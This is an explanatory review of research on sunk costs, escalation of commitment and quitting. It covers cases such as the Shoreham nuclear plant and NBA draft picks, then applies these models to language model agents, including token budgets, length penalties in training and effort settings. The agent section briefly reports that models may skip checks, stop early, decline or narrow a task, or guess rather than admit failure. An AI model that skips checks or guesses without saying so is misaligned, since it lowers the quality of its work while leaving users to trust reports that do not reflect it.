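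Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argued that the two cases contain different decision-makers, because only someone keen accepts the longer wait. Suppose a person is keen on half of their visits and lukewarm on the other half. They accept a 15-second wait in either mood but a 25-second wait only when keen. They never quit before the last ten seconds. Once ten seconds remain, they wait to the end on 90% of keen visits and 50% of lukewarm ones, however long they have already waited. The table shows 100 offers of each length.

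| Offer | Visits with ten seconds left | Visits on which they wait to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds, five already waited | 50 keen, 50 lukewarm | 45 + 25 = 70 of 100 (70%) |
| 25 seconds, 15 already waited | 50 keen | 45 of 50 (90%) |

An agent that has waited longer is more likely to finish, even though it ignores past waiting when deciding whether to continue. Ott and colleagues built a fuller version in which an agent's willingness to wait varies between offers and drifts randomly from second to second. The agent accepts an offer if its willingness exceeds the delay, and quits if its willingness falls below the time remaining. This reward-maximising agent also produced the pattern that Sweis and colleagues had found.

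Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, replied that the pattern in Ott and colleagues' model came from the quitting rule, not from selection. When they made the simulated agents accept every offer, the apparent sunk-cost effect was as strong as before. Under the quitting rule, the longer an agent waits, the further its willingness to wait can drift above the point at which it would quit. They regard this as a sensitivity to time spent that Ott and colleagues had built into the model.

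This reply is only partly convincing. An agent that has to accept a wait it doesn't want can still quit soon afterwards. If the lukewarm visits in the table had included 25-second waits, and the person had left after a few seconds each time, the 90% in the second row wouldn't change. Selection can continue throughout the wait because those whose interest fades leave. At any moment, the agent compares its willingness to wait only with the time remaining, as a forward-looking rule requires.

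Redish and colleagues also found that the effect appeared mainly in bad deals, where the remaining delay was longer than that individual would normally accept. This held for mice, rats and people tested online, but the difference between good and bad deals wasn't significant in the original laboratory data from people. They suggest that those who accepted a bad deal by mistake find it hard to give up the time they have already spent. But in their own simulations, the agent in Ott's model also showed a larger effect in bad deals, so this pattern doesn't distinguish between the explanations. Their strongest evidence is that the model couldn't match individual animals. Settings that reproduced a mouse's apparent sunk-cost effect gave the wrong rate of quitting as the remaining delay changed. This shows that the model is incomplete, but the missing part needn't be a response to sunk costs.

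In *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*, Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish (2021) found the sunk-cost pattern among people who did the video task online, but not among those who also had to click a button whenever it changed shade during the wait. The button may have stopped people from thinking about the time they had invested, but it also made more of them choose consistently between short and long delays. If their willingness to wait fluctuated less, selection would have produced less of the pattern.

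A better test would make the time people have already spent independent of how keen they are. Ott and colleagues proposed changing the remaining delay at random while someone is waiting, so that people with ten seconds left would have waited for different lengths of time by chance. In their simulations, the apparent effect disappeared under this procedure and returned when they made the agent more willing to keep waiting with each second it had waited. The same selection could inflate the result for arithmetic projects, where people reached a second decision only on projects they had wanted to start.

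### When past spending is a reason to continue

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that even a genuine response to past spending isn't always a mistake, because the spending may carry information, affect people's reputation, or limit what else they can afford.

Time already spent can carry information, as in the anagram example, and sometimes that information favours continuing. If buses come exactly every 20 minutes, someone who has waited for 15 should be less willing to take a taxi than someone who has just arrived. Past spending can also suggest that a project is promising, because somebody once thought it worth the money. The students with the nearly finished plane put its chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among those with the new proposal. But Arkes and Hutzel (2000), in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, told half of their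 participants exactly how likely a project was to succeed, and those people still showed a sunk-cost effect. Information can't explain the frozen dinner result either, since the two dinners were identical.

A manager who abandons their own project may look unreliable or seem to admit poor judgment. If this harms their career, continuing can be in their interest even when it wastes the company's money. This explanation fits Staw's role-play, especially because participants had to write a justification. But Arkes and Blumer also gave students a version of the plane story about a company called Acme, in which the students had no position of their own to protect. Of 58 students, 37 would finish Acme's plane, while only two of 37 would start it. Reputation also doesn't explain which frozen dinner people choose to eat at home. It is also uncertain whether having to answer for a decision changes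 escalation. A 2021 replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used very similar materials to *Deescalation strategies* but didn't reproduce the effects of accountability that paper had reported.

A limited budget gives people a forward-looking reason to continue when past spending has left them unable to afford the alternatives. Someone with $12,000 left from a $100,000 building fund can finish a $10,000 roof but can't start another house. Such cases may be common outside the laboratory, but they don't explain the theatre result. By Arkes and Blumer's calculation, the people who saved $2 had only about six cents a week more to spend on other entertainment, yet they used fewer tickets.

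Baliga and Ely (2011) add imperfect memory. Suppose a project's payoff is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. An investor who knows the payoff starts the project only if the payoff exceeds the initial cost. Later, the investor remembers the cost but not the payoff, and unexpectedly needs another $70 to finish. If starting cost $20, the payoff must be between $20 and $100, or $60 on average, so the investor should stop. If starting cost $60, the payoff must be between $60 and $100, or $80 on average, so the investor should finish. The larger sunk cost is a sensible reason to continue because it is evidence that the forgotten payoff was higher.

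High past costs can also be a reason to quit, since an expensive start may mean that the rest will be expensive too. Baliga and Ely tested both possibilities experimentally. With full information, people were less eager to finish projects that had cost more, but they became more eager to finish them when the task limited what they could remember. Limited memory could therefore explain some persistence with projects that people began long ago. It explains less about the arithmetic projects, where the screen showed the difficulty of the next problem and the chance of success at each decision.

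Kelly (2004) defends caring about the past for its own sake and sees nothing irrational in wanting earlier sacrifices, one's own or another person's, not to have been for nothing. If finishing a project would give those sacrifices a point, this preference is a reason to finish. Arkes and Blumer mention people who opposed ending the Vietnam War before victory because the lives already lost would have been wasted. On Kelly's view, wanting to redeem those deaths isn't in itself an error, although someone can still be wrong about whether fighting on would redeem them or whether it is worth more deaths.

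This could cover the theatregoers and perhaps the $5 dinner, if people feel eating it makes better use of their money. But it covers so much that it predicts little unless researchers measure the wish to redeem past effort separately from the choice to continue. It also can't justify overestimating a plane's chances of success on the grounds that the company has already paid for most of it.

### Holding on to a goal

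In a task from Holton and colleagues (2024), people build towards a goal over a series of choices. At each choice, they can continue with that goal or abandon their progress and start on another that has become more attractive.

Progress here reduces the work that remains, so it isn't merely a sunk cost. Suppose each goal needs 100 points and the current one yields ten a turn. A person with 60 points needs four more turns, while a new goal that yields 20 a turn would take five, so they should stay. A person with only 40 points would need six more turns, so they should switch. Someone who stays at 40 points is too committed, which we can tell just by counting the turns ahead.

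Holton and colleagues found that people often stuck with a goal when they should have left it. While pursuing a goal, they became less sensitive to the value of the alternatives but stayed sensitive to changes in the goal. Those who persisted more also paid more attention to goal-related things in a separate task. In brain scans of 30 people, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options, predicted how strongly each person committed to a goal.

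They then tested 26 patients with brain damage. Those with damage to this region were less committed to their goals and did better at the task as a result. The other participants' extra persistence therefore seems to have been a poor strategy in this task, though ignoring alternatives may help people finish things elsewhere. This kind of persistence may also have little to do with regret over wasted effort, because a person who has stopped noticing the alternatives will stay too long even if they don't care about what they have already put in.

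## Failing projects, near-finished tasks and what field records show

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Researchers study it outside the laboratory using case histories, company files and sports statistics. In an experiment with a small task, they can vary how much people have already invested while keeping the task's prospects the same, but they can't do this with a large project such as a power station. Past spending in these records was not random, so those who spent more may have had better reasons to continue.

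### A nuclear plant that never opened

In the mid-1960s the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced it would build a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, chose this case because most research on escalation had studied individuals, not organisations. The two middle rows of the table come from the magazine RAIN (1977), which noted that LILCO raised the estimate almost every year.

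| When | Cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | $75 million | 1973 |
| 1976 | $969 million | May 1979 |
| 1977 | About $1.2 billion | Autumn 1980 |
| 1989 | Over $5 billion | Abandoned |

In 1976 the plant was about two and a half years from completion. After another year of work, it was about three years away. Some of the extra cost came from general inflation and from LILCO's decision in 1968 to make the plant about 50% larger, but those two changes would only have raised the cost from $75 million to roughly $430 million by 1989.

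Ross and Staw found support for a model in which the reasons for continuing change over time. At first, people continue because they expect the project to pay off. Once that becomes doubtful, personal and social reasons matter more, such as wanting to justify an earlier decision or not wanting to lose face. Eventually the reasons become institutional, because the organisation's finances and politics depend on the project.

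LILCO's early decisions fit the first stage. Demand for electricity on Long Island was growing by more than 10% a year, and the federal government was urging power companies to build nuclear plants. The outlook got much worse after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, when regulators began to require evacuation plans drawn up with local governments. In 1983 the county legislature voted 15 to 1 that the area couldn't be safely evacuated, and the governor told state officials not to approve any plan that LILCO sponsored. LILCO still finished the plant in 1984 and got permission to test it at 5% of full power. By then it had invested so much in Shoreham that abandoning the plant could have bankrupted the company.

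LILCO finally agreed in 1989 not to operate the Shoreham plant, in a deal with the state that passed most of the cost on to Long Island residents. According to the New York State Comptroller, LILCO put the cost of building the plant at $5.6 billion and the cost of closing it at another $965 million.

The order of the reasons is hard to test with a case like this, because people have no failure to justify until a project goes wrong, so personal reasons will almost always seem to come later. Ross and Staw also picked a project that ended badly. If the county had agreed to an evacuation plan, the same decisions might now look like determination. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* attributes much of the trouble to changing regulations and organised opposition, and LILCO could hardly have foreseen all of that in 1966.

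### A bad total from sensible decisions

A project can lose a lot of money because its original budget was wrong, even if every decision to continue was right. *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment* (Camerer and Weber, 1998) illustrates this with a simplified version of the film *Titanic*. A studio budgets $150 million for a film it expects to earn $200 million. Partway through, it has spent $200 million and needs another $85 million. If half a film is worth nothing, the studio should finish it, because finishing would lose $85 million overall and stopping would lose $200 million.

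This can happen repeatedly. Suppose a company expects a finished plant to earn $1 billion, and its engineers say finishing will cost $600 million. The company should continue. If it spends the $600 million and the engineers then ask for another $600 million, it should continue again, for the same reason. After five rounds it has spent $3 billion on a plant worth $1 billion, even though each choice looked good on the latest estimate. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues built a computer model of project spending that also produces apparent escalation without any errors in the decisions.

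A company in that position should eventually stop believing its engineers, though. If finishing has always cost at least twice what they said, then when they next estimate $600 million, the real cost will probably be $1.2 billion or more, and the company should quit. To show that LILCO escalated irrationally, we would need to know what it could reasonably have expected each year, which is hard to reconstruct decades later.

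### Expensive basketball players

Professional basketball offers better records, because each player's performance and playing time are public. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) take turns choosing new players in an annual draft. A team that uses an early pick on one player gives up everyone else it could have chosen. By the player's second season, that is a sunk cost, and the team should decide how much to play him based on how good he is.

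Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, found that teams gave more playing time to players they had drafted early, and kept them longer, even after accounting for performance, injuries, trades and position. Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, put the effect at about 23 extra minutes in the second season and 14 in the fifth for each place earlier in the draft. The first pick would play 638 more minutes in his second season than an equally productive 29th pick. Very few players play more than 3,000 minutes in a season.

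One objection is that draft position also contains information about ability. Suppose scouts expected one player to score 20 points a game and another to score 12, and both scored 14 last season. If the scouts' forecast and one season's record are equally reliable, the best estimates for next season are 17 and 13, so the coach should still prefer the first player. If both average 14 over four seasons, the estimates become 15.2 and 13.6. A sensible coach's decisions would therefore also show an effect of draft position that shrinks over a player's career.

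Camerer and Weber tested this with 229 players from the 1986 to 1991 drafts. They first repeated the original analysis and got nearly the same result. They then added an outside expert's pre-draft ranking of the players and the quality of each player's substitutes. Substitutes matter because the worst teams generally choose first, so an early pick may play a lot because his team has nobody better. Draft position still predicted playing time, although the effect faded sooner.

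Their most careful test had two steps. First, they predicted each player's performance in a given season from his earlier performance and his draft position. They then estimated

minutes = *a* + *b* × predicted performance + *d* × draft position + other factors.

In practice they used ten performance statistics instead of one. The prediction already includes any information about those statistics that draft position carries, so *d* should be zero if teams care only about how well a player is likely to perform. The table gives the extra minutes per season for each place earlier in the draft.

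| Analysis | Second season | Fifth season |
|---|---|---|
| Staw and Hoang | 23 | 14 |
| Camerer and Weber, same method | 22 | 11 |
| Camerer and Weber, two-step method | 14 | 2 |

The two-step effect was statistically significant in the second and third seasons but not afterwards. At 14 minutes a season per draft place, the first pick would play about 2.4 minutes more per game than an equally promising 15th pick. The bias is small, but any bias is surprising in a business where everyone sees the results every night and owners often work closely with the managers who chose the players.

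Something other than sunk costs may explain the bias. Camerer and Weber point out that the team most optimistic about a player is the most likely to draft him, and it may then take a couple of seasons to lower its opinion. Teams might also play early picks more at first to find out how good they are. The two-step method accounts only for what draft position reveals about the recorded statistics, so it misses any other strengths scouts may have noticed.

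Leeds and colleagues instead compared playing time across the boundary between the first and second draft rounds, using data on 409 players drafted between 1995 and 2005. In those years, first-round picks got guaranteed three-year contracts, while second-round picks got much smaller ones, often with no guarantee. The last player picked in the first round is probably about as good as the first player picked in the second, but costs his team much more. If sunk money affects playing time, the first-round player should therefore play more. The study found no such advantage, and in the few analyses with a significant difference, the first-round players played less.

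This is good evidence against a large effect of money, but it may miss a small one. Fewer second-round players make a team, so those who do may have strengths that the statistics don't capture, which would hide some favouritism towards the first round. The comparison also can't detect a preference for early picks that grows gradually with draft position. The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes a later analysis that used salaries instead of draft position and found that the better paid of two equally good players got slightly more playing time. But salaries, like draft positions, partly reflect what a team expects from a player.

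Evidence from other businesses is weaker. Camerer and Weber found only three comparable field studies. In one, banks' tendency to write off bad loans was linked to changes of management. In another, supervisors' ratings of employees depended on whether the supervisors had hired them. In the third, entrepreneurs who had founded their businesses invested more than those who had bought them. All three results could mean that people escalate, or that people who make a loan, hire someone or start a business already think well of their choice and change their minds slowly.

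### Which causes have support

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of more than 35 years of research on the causes of escalation. According to *The psychology of project termination*, three causes had received much more attention than the rest: sunk costs, people's need to justify their own decisions, and how close a project is to completion. Each was associated with more escalation on average.

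The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* takes the meta-analysis as evidence that escalation has several causes and isn't a single bias. Managers may be protecting their image or have different interests from the owners, and people may lack information or other options. Telling a manager to ignore sunk costs won't help if the manager continues because cancelling the project would end their career, but letting someone else decide might.

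*Rethinking Project Escalation* (Berente, Salge and colleagues, 2022) reviews 15 published cases of organisations whose large computer-system projects were in trouble. It argues that decision-makers draw on different accepted ideas about what makes a project legitimate at different stages. As at Shoreham, the reasons for continuing seem to change over time. But the review has no comparison group of projects that managers cancelled early, so it can't show which reasons prolonged the work.

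### Speeding up near the end

Closeness to completion has the longest history of the three most-studied causes. Clark Hull proposed in 1932 that animals respond more strongly the nearer they are to a goal, and he later found that rats ran faster down an alley as they approached food. Psychologists call this the goal-gradient effect.

Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) found that café customers with a buy-ten-get-one-free loyalty card bought coffee more often as they got closer to the free one. Customers slowed down when they started a new card and then sped up again, which a growing coffee habit would not explain. In the same paper, people who earned gift certificates by rating songs on a website visited more often as they approached the reward and kept rating for longer before they stopped, so getting closer to a reward affected persistence as well as speed.

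Customers given a 12-space coffee card with two stamps already on it finished sooner than customers given an ordinary ten-space card, although both groups had to buy ten coffees. Kivetz and colleagues concluded that effort depends on the proportion of the distance to the reward that remains. On the ordinary card, 100% of the distance remains at the start and 50% after five coffees, compared with 83% and 42% on the card with the free stamps.

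Nunes and Drèze (2006) tested a similar head start at a car wash, with 300 loyalty cards. Half the cards needed eight stamps for a free wash, and the other half needed ten but came with two already stamped. Customers completed 34% of the cards with a head start and 19% of the others. With 150 cards of each kind, the true difference is plausibly between about 5 and 25 percentage points.

The customers hadn't paid for the two free stamps, so the stamps weren't a sunk cost, and they didn't bring the reward any closer. Feeling that they had already started was apparently enough to keep some people going. However, people can also fail to complete a loyalty card because they forget or lose it, which isn't quite the same as deciding to quit.

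### Money spent or work remaining

Projects that have cost more are usually nearer completion, so it is hard for research on sunk costs to separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of being nearly finished. Arkes and Blumer's story about the unfinished plane had this problem.

Conlon and Garland (1993) described a development project to people, independently varying how much had been spent and how close the project was to completion. People were more willing to spend the rest of the budget when the project was closer to completion, but the amount already spent made no reliable difference. *The critical point*, an article for project managers, describes Conlon and Garland's argument that earlier research may have overstated the effect of sunk costs. However, the projects were imaginary, and reading that a project is 90% complete may suggest that it is going well.

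Spending can discourage people from continuing when it doesn't bring them closer to finishing. Garland, Sandefur and Rogers found in 1990 that petroleum geologists became less willing to keep drilling as the number of dry wells grew. Each dry well cost money but also gave them a reason to expect the next one to be dry.

A person who ignores sunk costs can still look as though they care about them. Suppose a 12-hour project pays 100, but only when it is finished, and other work pays 20 an hour. Nobody should start the project on these terms, but someone might be partway through it when the other work comes up.

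| Hours already spent | Hours left | Project's return per remaining hour | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | Drop it |
| 6 | 6 | 16.7 | Drop it |
| 7 | 5 | 20 | Either |
| 8 | 4 | 25 | Finish it |
| 10 | 2 | 50 | Finish it |

With ten hours left, the project returns 10 an hour, so the person should drop it. With two hours left, it returns 50 an hour, so they should finish. A researcher who recorded only the first and last columns would find that people persist when they have spent more time, and might call it a sunk-cost effect. To tell whether hours spent or hours left explain the decision, the researcher needs a project that has overrun. Someone who has worked for ten hours and discovers that ten more remain should drop the project, just like someone who has worked for two hours and has ten left.

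Being nearly finished is also a reason to continue only if the reward is still available. If there is just a 30% chance that anyone will pay for the finished project, the last two hours return 15 an hour on average, and the person should leave it unfinished. Shoreham was physically complete in 1984, but LILCO couldn't run it at full power without an evacuation plan.

Biologists made the same mistake about animals. Robert Trivers proposed in 1972 that parents favour older offspring because they have invested more in them. Dawkins and Carlisle replied in 1976 that older offspring are a better investment because they need less further care. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes an experiment by Maestripieri and Alleva (1991) that separated past investment from future return. Mother mice raised either four or eight pups for eight days before the experimenters brought in a male intruder. Some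 of the mothers with eight pups had lost four of them a few hours before the intruder arrived. These mothers defended their litters no more fiercely than mothers who had only ever had four, and less fiercely than those who still had eight.

### Falling opportunity costs

The project example also suggests a reason for the goal gradient. With ten hours left, finishing means giving up 200 from other work, but with two hours left it means giving up only 40 for the same reward. Emanuel, Katzir and Liberman (2022) proposed a similar opportunity-cost model to explain why people work harder near a deadline. In their model, working on the task means giving up less of other things when little time remains, so people are willing to put in more effort.

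This connects the goal gradient to Kurzban and colleagues' theory that effort feels unpleasant because of what else a person could be doing. If both are right, the last stretch of a task should feel easier than the middle, even when the work is identical. The difference should appear mainly in people who have something else worth doing, since someone with no alternatives gives up nothing at any stage. An experiment could test this by offering people different amounts of money to leave at different points.

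Opportunity cost can explain why café customers sped up. If a free coffee is worth $3, a customer with ten purchases to go earns 30 cents towards it with each one, while a customer with one to go earns the full $3. But it can't explain the effect of the head start, because both kinds of card required ten more coffees. People seem to use the proportion already completed as a rough guide to how close they are. This usually works, but it can mislead them when someone else chooses the starting point. It could also mislead managers of a project like Shoreham if they measure progress by how much of the budget they have spent.

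### Tossing a coin to decide

Researchers who study failing projects look for people who quit too late, so their studies can't show whether quitting late is more common than quitting early. To investigate this question, Levitt (2021) set up a website where people struggling with a decision, such as whether to leave a job or end a relationship, could toss a virtual coin. One side meant making the change and the other meant keeping things as they were. Users tossed the coin more than 20,000 times, and Levitt surveyed them two and six months later.

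People didn't have to follow the coin toss, but those it assigned to make a change were more likely to make one. For important decisions, they were also happier six months later than those assigned to stay put. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been alike at the start. Comparing people who quit with people who stayed would be much less informative, because people with better alternatives are more likely to quit.

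Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people quit when the coin came up "quit" and 40% quit when it came up "stay", and that people whose coin came up "quit" ended up 0.3 points happier on average, on a ten-point scale, than those whose coin came up "stay". If the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did, the whole difference comes from the 20% whose choice it changed. Those people gained an average of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5 points by quitting.

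Under a forward-looking stopping rule, people should quit at about the point where staying and leaving are worth the same, so someone undecided enough to toss a coin should do about equally well either way. Levitt's result suggests that many of the people who tossed a coin had already passed that point and were being too cautious.

However, the participants chose to take part. They visited a website connected with the *Freakonomics* books, were already considering a change, and were willing to let a coin influence the decision. The sample therefore left out people who had already quit too early and people who had never thought of leaving. Many participants also didn't answer the later surveys, and those who were pleased with a change they had made may have been more likely to reply. The happiness reported after six months also may not last.

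The experiment also doesn't show why people had waited. Some may have been reluctant to waste the years they had put into a job or relationship, but others may have been afraid of the unknown or of hurting someone.

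## What effort and opportunity cost could mean for a language model agent

Most of the people in the earlier sections gave something up by continuing a task, such as an evening, another job or a rest. It is less clear what a language model agent gives up. Its network usually stays the same throughout a task, so it doesn't wear out, and often no other task is waiting. To apply models of human quitting to agents, researchers have to decide what in an agent could correspond to each quantity in those models.

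Effort could be measured as the number of tokens an agent generates at each step, and persistence as the number of steps or tokens before it stops. Expectancy could be the chance of success the agent states when asked. In *BAGEN* (2026), for example, agents must either estimate a range for the budget they will need or answer "impossible". Such answers may have little to do with when an agent stops, so researchers would need to test whether they predict it.

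Fatigue corresponds only loosely to an agent's context window (the limited amount of text a model can handle at once) filling up as it works. Sunk costs have a closer counterpart in the agent's past work, which reaches it only as text in that window and as files it has changed. A researcher can therefore give two copies of the same agent different histories, which is impossible with a person.

### Three kinds of cost

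An agent's work takes the user's or operator's money and time, but this may not restrain the agent at all. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) describes an agent using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, that had to research a market and write a brief. Its instructions did not limit how much it read. Avilla set a spending cap of ten cents. The platform enforces the cap only between requests to the model, so it paused the agent at 12 cents, after about 14 seconds and before the agent had written anything. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued and finished at $1.83. A researcher who had only the log up to the pause might think the agent gave up almost immediately.

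The setup also imposes limits, such as the size of the context window and caps on steps or tokens. Some of these limits cut the agent off, while others influence it through the text it reads. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a countdown of remaining tokens that the platform inserts into the model's text. The model can overrun this budget, but if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, it may decline the task, narrow it or stop early with a partial result. The countdown can also mislead the model, because it resets to the full amount if a program shortens the conversation midway without passing on the remaining budget.

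Training can also make a model behave as if continuing had a cost, which needn't match what the user pays. If Anthropic doubled its prices, an agent with no information about prices would work as long as before. An agent that learned in training to keep its work short may stop when the user would willingly pay for more.

### How training puts a price on tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that if the score depends only on the final answer, a correct answer gets the same score after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Developers can make longer attempts score lower by subtracting a length penalty from the score.

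Suppose success is worth 1 point and each token subtracts 0.00001 points. Another 10,000 tokens subtract 0.1 points, so they are worth using only if they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. This is the same comparison as in the value-of-computation formula, except that the developer sets the penalty per token.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes an adjustable version in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Each request states an effort level *b* from 1 to 100, and a response with *ℓ* reasoning tokens loses

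min{*C*, *k*(*b*) × *ℓ* / *L*}, where *k*(*b*) = *k*₀ exp[−(*b* − *b*₀) / *τ*].

*L* is a reference length and *C* is the largest penalty allowed. *k*₀ is the penalty rate at *b*₀, the lowest effort level used in training, and raising *b* by *τ* cuts the rate to about 37% of its previous value. Training compares each response only with others at the same effort level, so a long response at level 100 isn't at a disadvantage to a short one at level 25.

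Below the cap, the best length is where one more token raises the chance of success by exactly its price. Suppose the chance of solving a problem within *ℓ* tokens is 0.9 × (1 − e^(−*ℓ*/10,000)), so each further token helps a little less.

| Price per token | Best length in tokens | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 8,100 | 50% |
| 0.00002 | 15,000 | 70% |
| 0.00001 | 22,000 | 80% |
| 0.000005 | 28,900 | 85% |

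Each halving of the price adds about 6,900 tokens but raises success by less each time. DeepSeek chose an exponential price because of these diminishing returns. If returns fall roughly as they do here, equal steps in the effort level add roughly equal numbers of tokens.

### Failing quickly is not the same as quitting

If every attempt at a problem fails, their scores differ only by the length penalty. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, an attempt that fails after 5,000 tokens scores −0.05 and one that fails after 25,000 scores −0.25, so training favours the shorter failure. This could teach a model to stop early on hopeless problems. But if admitting failure scores the same as a wrong answer, a length penalty alone encourages guessing more than admitting failure, because a short guess with a 1% chance of being right scores slightly higher on average than an equally short admission.

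Some developers penalise length only in correct answers, which *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* says can make training more stable. Failed attempts then score the same whatever their length, so the penalty doesn't train the model to give up. Others use a milder penalty on harder problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that judges difficulty by how often the model succeeds. *CODA* (2026) defends a smaller penalty per token on harder questions because extra work keeps helping for longer. That makes sense for hard problems but not for impossible ones, which look hardest because the model never solves them. Two agents that gave the same estimate of their chances could therefore stop at very different points because their training penalised length differently.

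The cap in DeepSeek's formula could produce behavior that looks like a sunk-cost effect. Suppose the penalty is 0.00001 per token and is capped at 0.3, so it stops growing at 30,000 tokens. Because further tokens then add no penalty, a model could learn to persist more after 30,000 tokens than after 10,000 without giving any weight to its past work.

### Effort settings

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists five levels, from low to max, and calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At lower levels, Claude reasons less about the same problem and makes fewer tool calls. OpenAI offers a similar setting, which can go as low as "none" on some models. A high setting makes the user wait longer for responses and, according to Anthropic, uses up the user's limits faster.

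The effort setting changes more than effort in the psychologists' sense. At low effort on long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. Stopping early reduces persistence, while skipping a check lowers the standard of the work, as when the overloaded pharmacist stopped checking prescriptions. A researcher who lowered the setting and saw only shorter runs couldn't tell whether the model had stopped early or skipped steps.

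In DeepSeek's model, the effort setting works more like a smaller penalty on effort than a higher effort ceiling of the kind described in motivational intensity theory. Raising that ceiling should make no difference on easy tasks. But when DeepSeek raised the setting from 25 to 100, responses became two to three times as long on all eight sets of test problems, including a set of science questions on which accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

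On a set of very hard maths problems, accuracy rose from 25% to 66% as the average response grew from about 29,000 tokens to 86,000. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each token deducts 0.00001, the extra 57,000 tokens would deduct 0.57 points for a gain of about 0.4. They would be worth using if the deduction were half as large. When the model worked as a programming agent, higher effort always meant more tokens, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports plateaus and dips in the success rate at intermediate settings.

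### Does an agent have an opportunity cost?

A language model agent usually has no obvious opportunity cost. Kurzban and colleagues' theory depends on mental mechanisms that can work on only a few tasks at once. A company can run another copy of a model for the next job, so an agent fixing one bug isn't keeping itself from another. If computers are scarce, the company gives up the other job, and the agent may have no information about it.

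A shared budget creates a real opportunity cost. Suppose an agent has 10,000 tokens left and two unfinished subtasks. Spending the tokens on the first would raise its chance of success by 12 percentage points, while spending them on the second would raise its chance by 20. The agent should drop the first subtask, even though it would be worth 10,000 tokens on its own at the earlier price. Opportunity costs can also arise within a single task. *PORA* (2026) points out that long reasoning before one action uses up computation that an agent may need later to gather evidence or check its work.

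An experimenter can therefore add or remove opportunity cost by changing the setup. So far, the evidence mostly suggests that models don't respond to it. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. In one version, each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15. A model that weighed the alternatives should have used more tokens on valuable questions, but the average correlation between points and tokens was between 0.00 and 0.11. Position mattered much more. Models used most of their tokens on the early questions, and the correlation between position and tokens was −0.48 in the longest exams. Telling models to plan made them cover more questions, but didn't make them favour the valuable ones.

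Most of these were fairly small models without tools, and they worked through each exam in one continuous stretch of text with no countdown, so they had little way to ration a budget. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents that had tools and a running count of their remaining actions. Each contest had six problems and one budget, set at 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit. Wang and colleagues then used the model's separate attempts at each problem to work out the best way to divide the budget. Across the tests with and without tools, that division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons. As agents on the 20% budget, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 missed problems they could have solved mainly because they had spent the budget on others.

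No agent could match a division chosen with hindsight, so this gap overstates the mistake. A fairer comparison is with a simple rule that made three models try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. All three did better on programming with the rule, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.6 correct answers out of six to 4.1. On maths and abstract puzzles, the rule helped in some cases and hurt in others. So the models could have avoided at least some of their poor allocation, mainly where an early test gave useful information about whether to go on.

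### Copied words and unhelpful tokens

Language models learn from text in which people complain, lose patience and give up. An agent may therefore write that it has spent long enough on a bug and should move on, without having compared the bug with other work it could do. It might write this after forty seconds, whereas a person would probably have worked on the bug for hours first. The statement can still affect what the agent does next, because it becomes part of the model's input. Unless such statements appear more often when effort or opportunity cost is higher, they are not good evidence that the agent weighed either.

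Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, warns that generating more tokens isn't the same as making progress, and that failed reasoning traces can contain more hedging or repetition than successful ones. Training may also reward features of long responses for their own sake, so a model could keep writing after its accuracy stops improving.

Wang proposes giving the same model the same problem many times with randomly assigned token budgets, and asking for an answer when the reasoning ends or the budget runs out. If accuracy rises with the budget, extra tokens help on average, even if many long attempts fail. If accuracy levels off while the reasoning keeps getting longer, most of the extra tokens are wasted. The experiment would also measure how much another 10,000 tokens improve accuracy, which is needed to judge whether an agent stopped too early or too late.

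### What each model predicts

The human models make different predictions about agents. To test these predictions, researchers should tell the agent the payoffs and limits plainly and check that it can report them correctly. They should also look at individual runs, since averaging can hide a sudden stop, and record forced cut-offs separately from quitting.

To test for a sunk-cost effect, two copies of an agent could receive the same half-finished program, the same list of remaining steps and the same stated chance of success. Each would also get a log of past work, one recording 5,000 tokens and the other 200,000. The logs should be equally long, so that neither takes up more of the context window, and they shouldn't describe extra failures, because past failures are a good reason to expect more. In the self-efficacy test, the agent should be told that a solution exists, because confidence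 can otherwise be a reason to quit sooner.

| Model | What to change | Predicted response | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost | The value of other subtasks that share a fixed budget | The agent leaves the present subtask sooner when the others are worth more | It stays equally long whatever the others are worth |
| Effort ceiling | Difficulty, in small steps up to impossible, with a low and a high reward | Tokens per step rise and then drop suddenly, at a harder level when the reward is high | Tokens keep rising on tasks that the agent rates as impossible, or a higher reward raises them on easy tasks of known difficulty |
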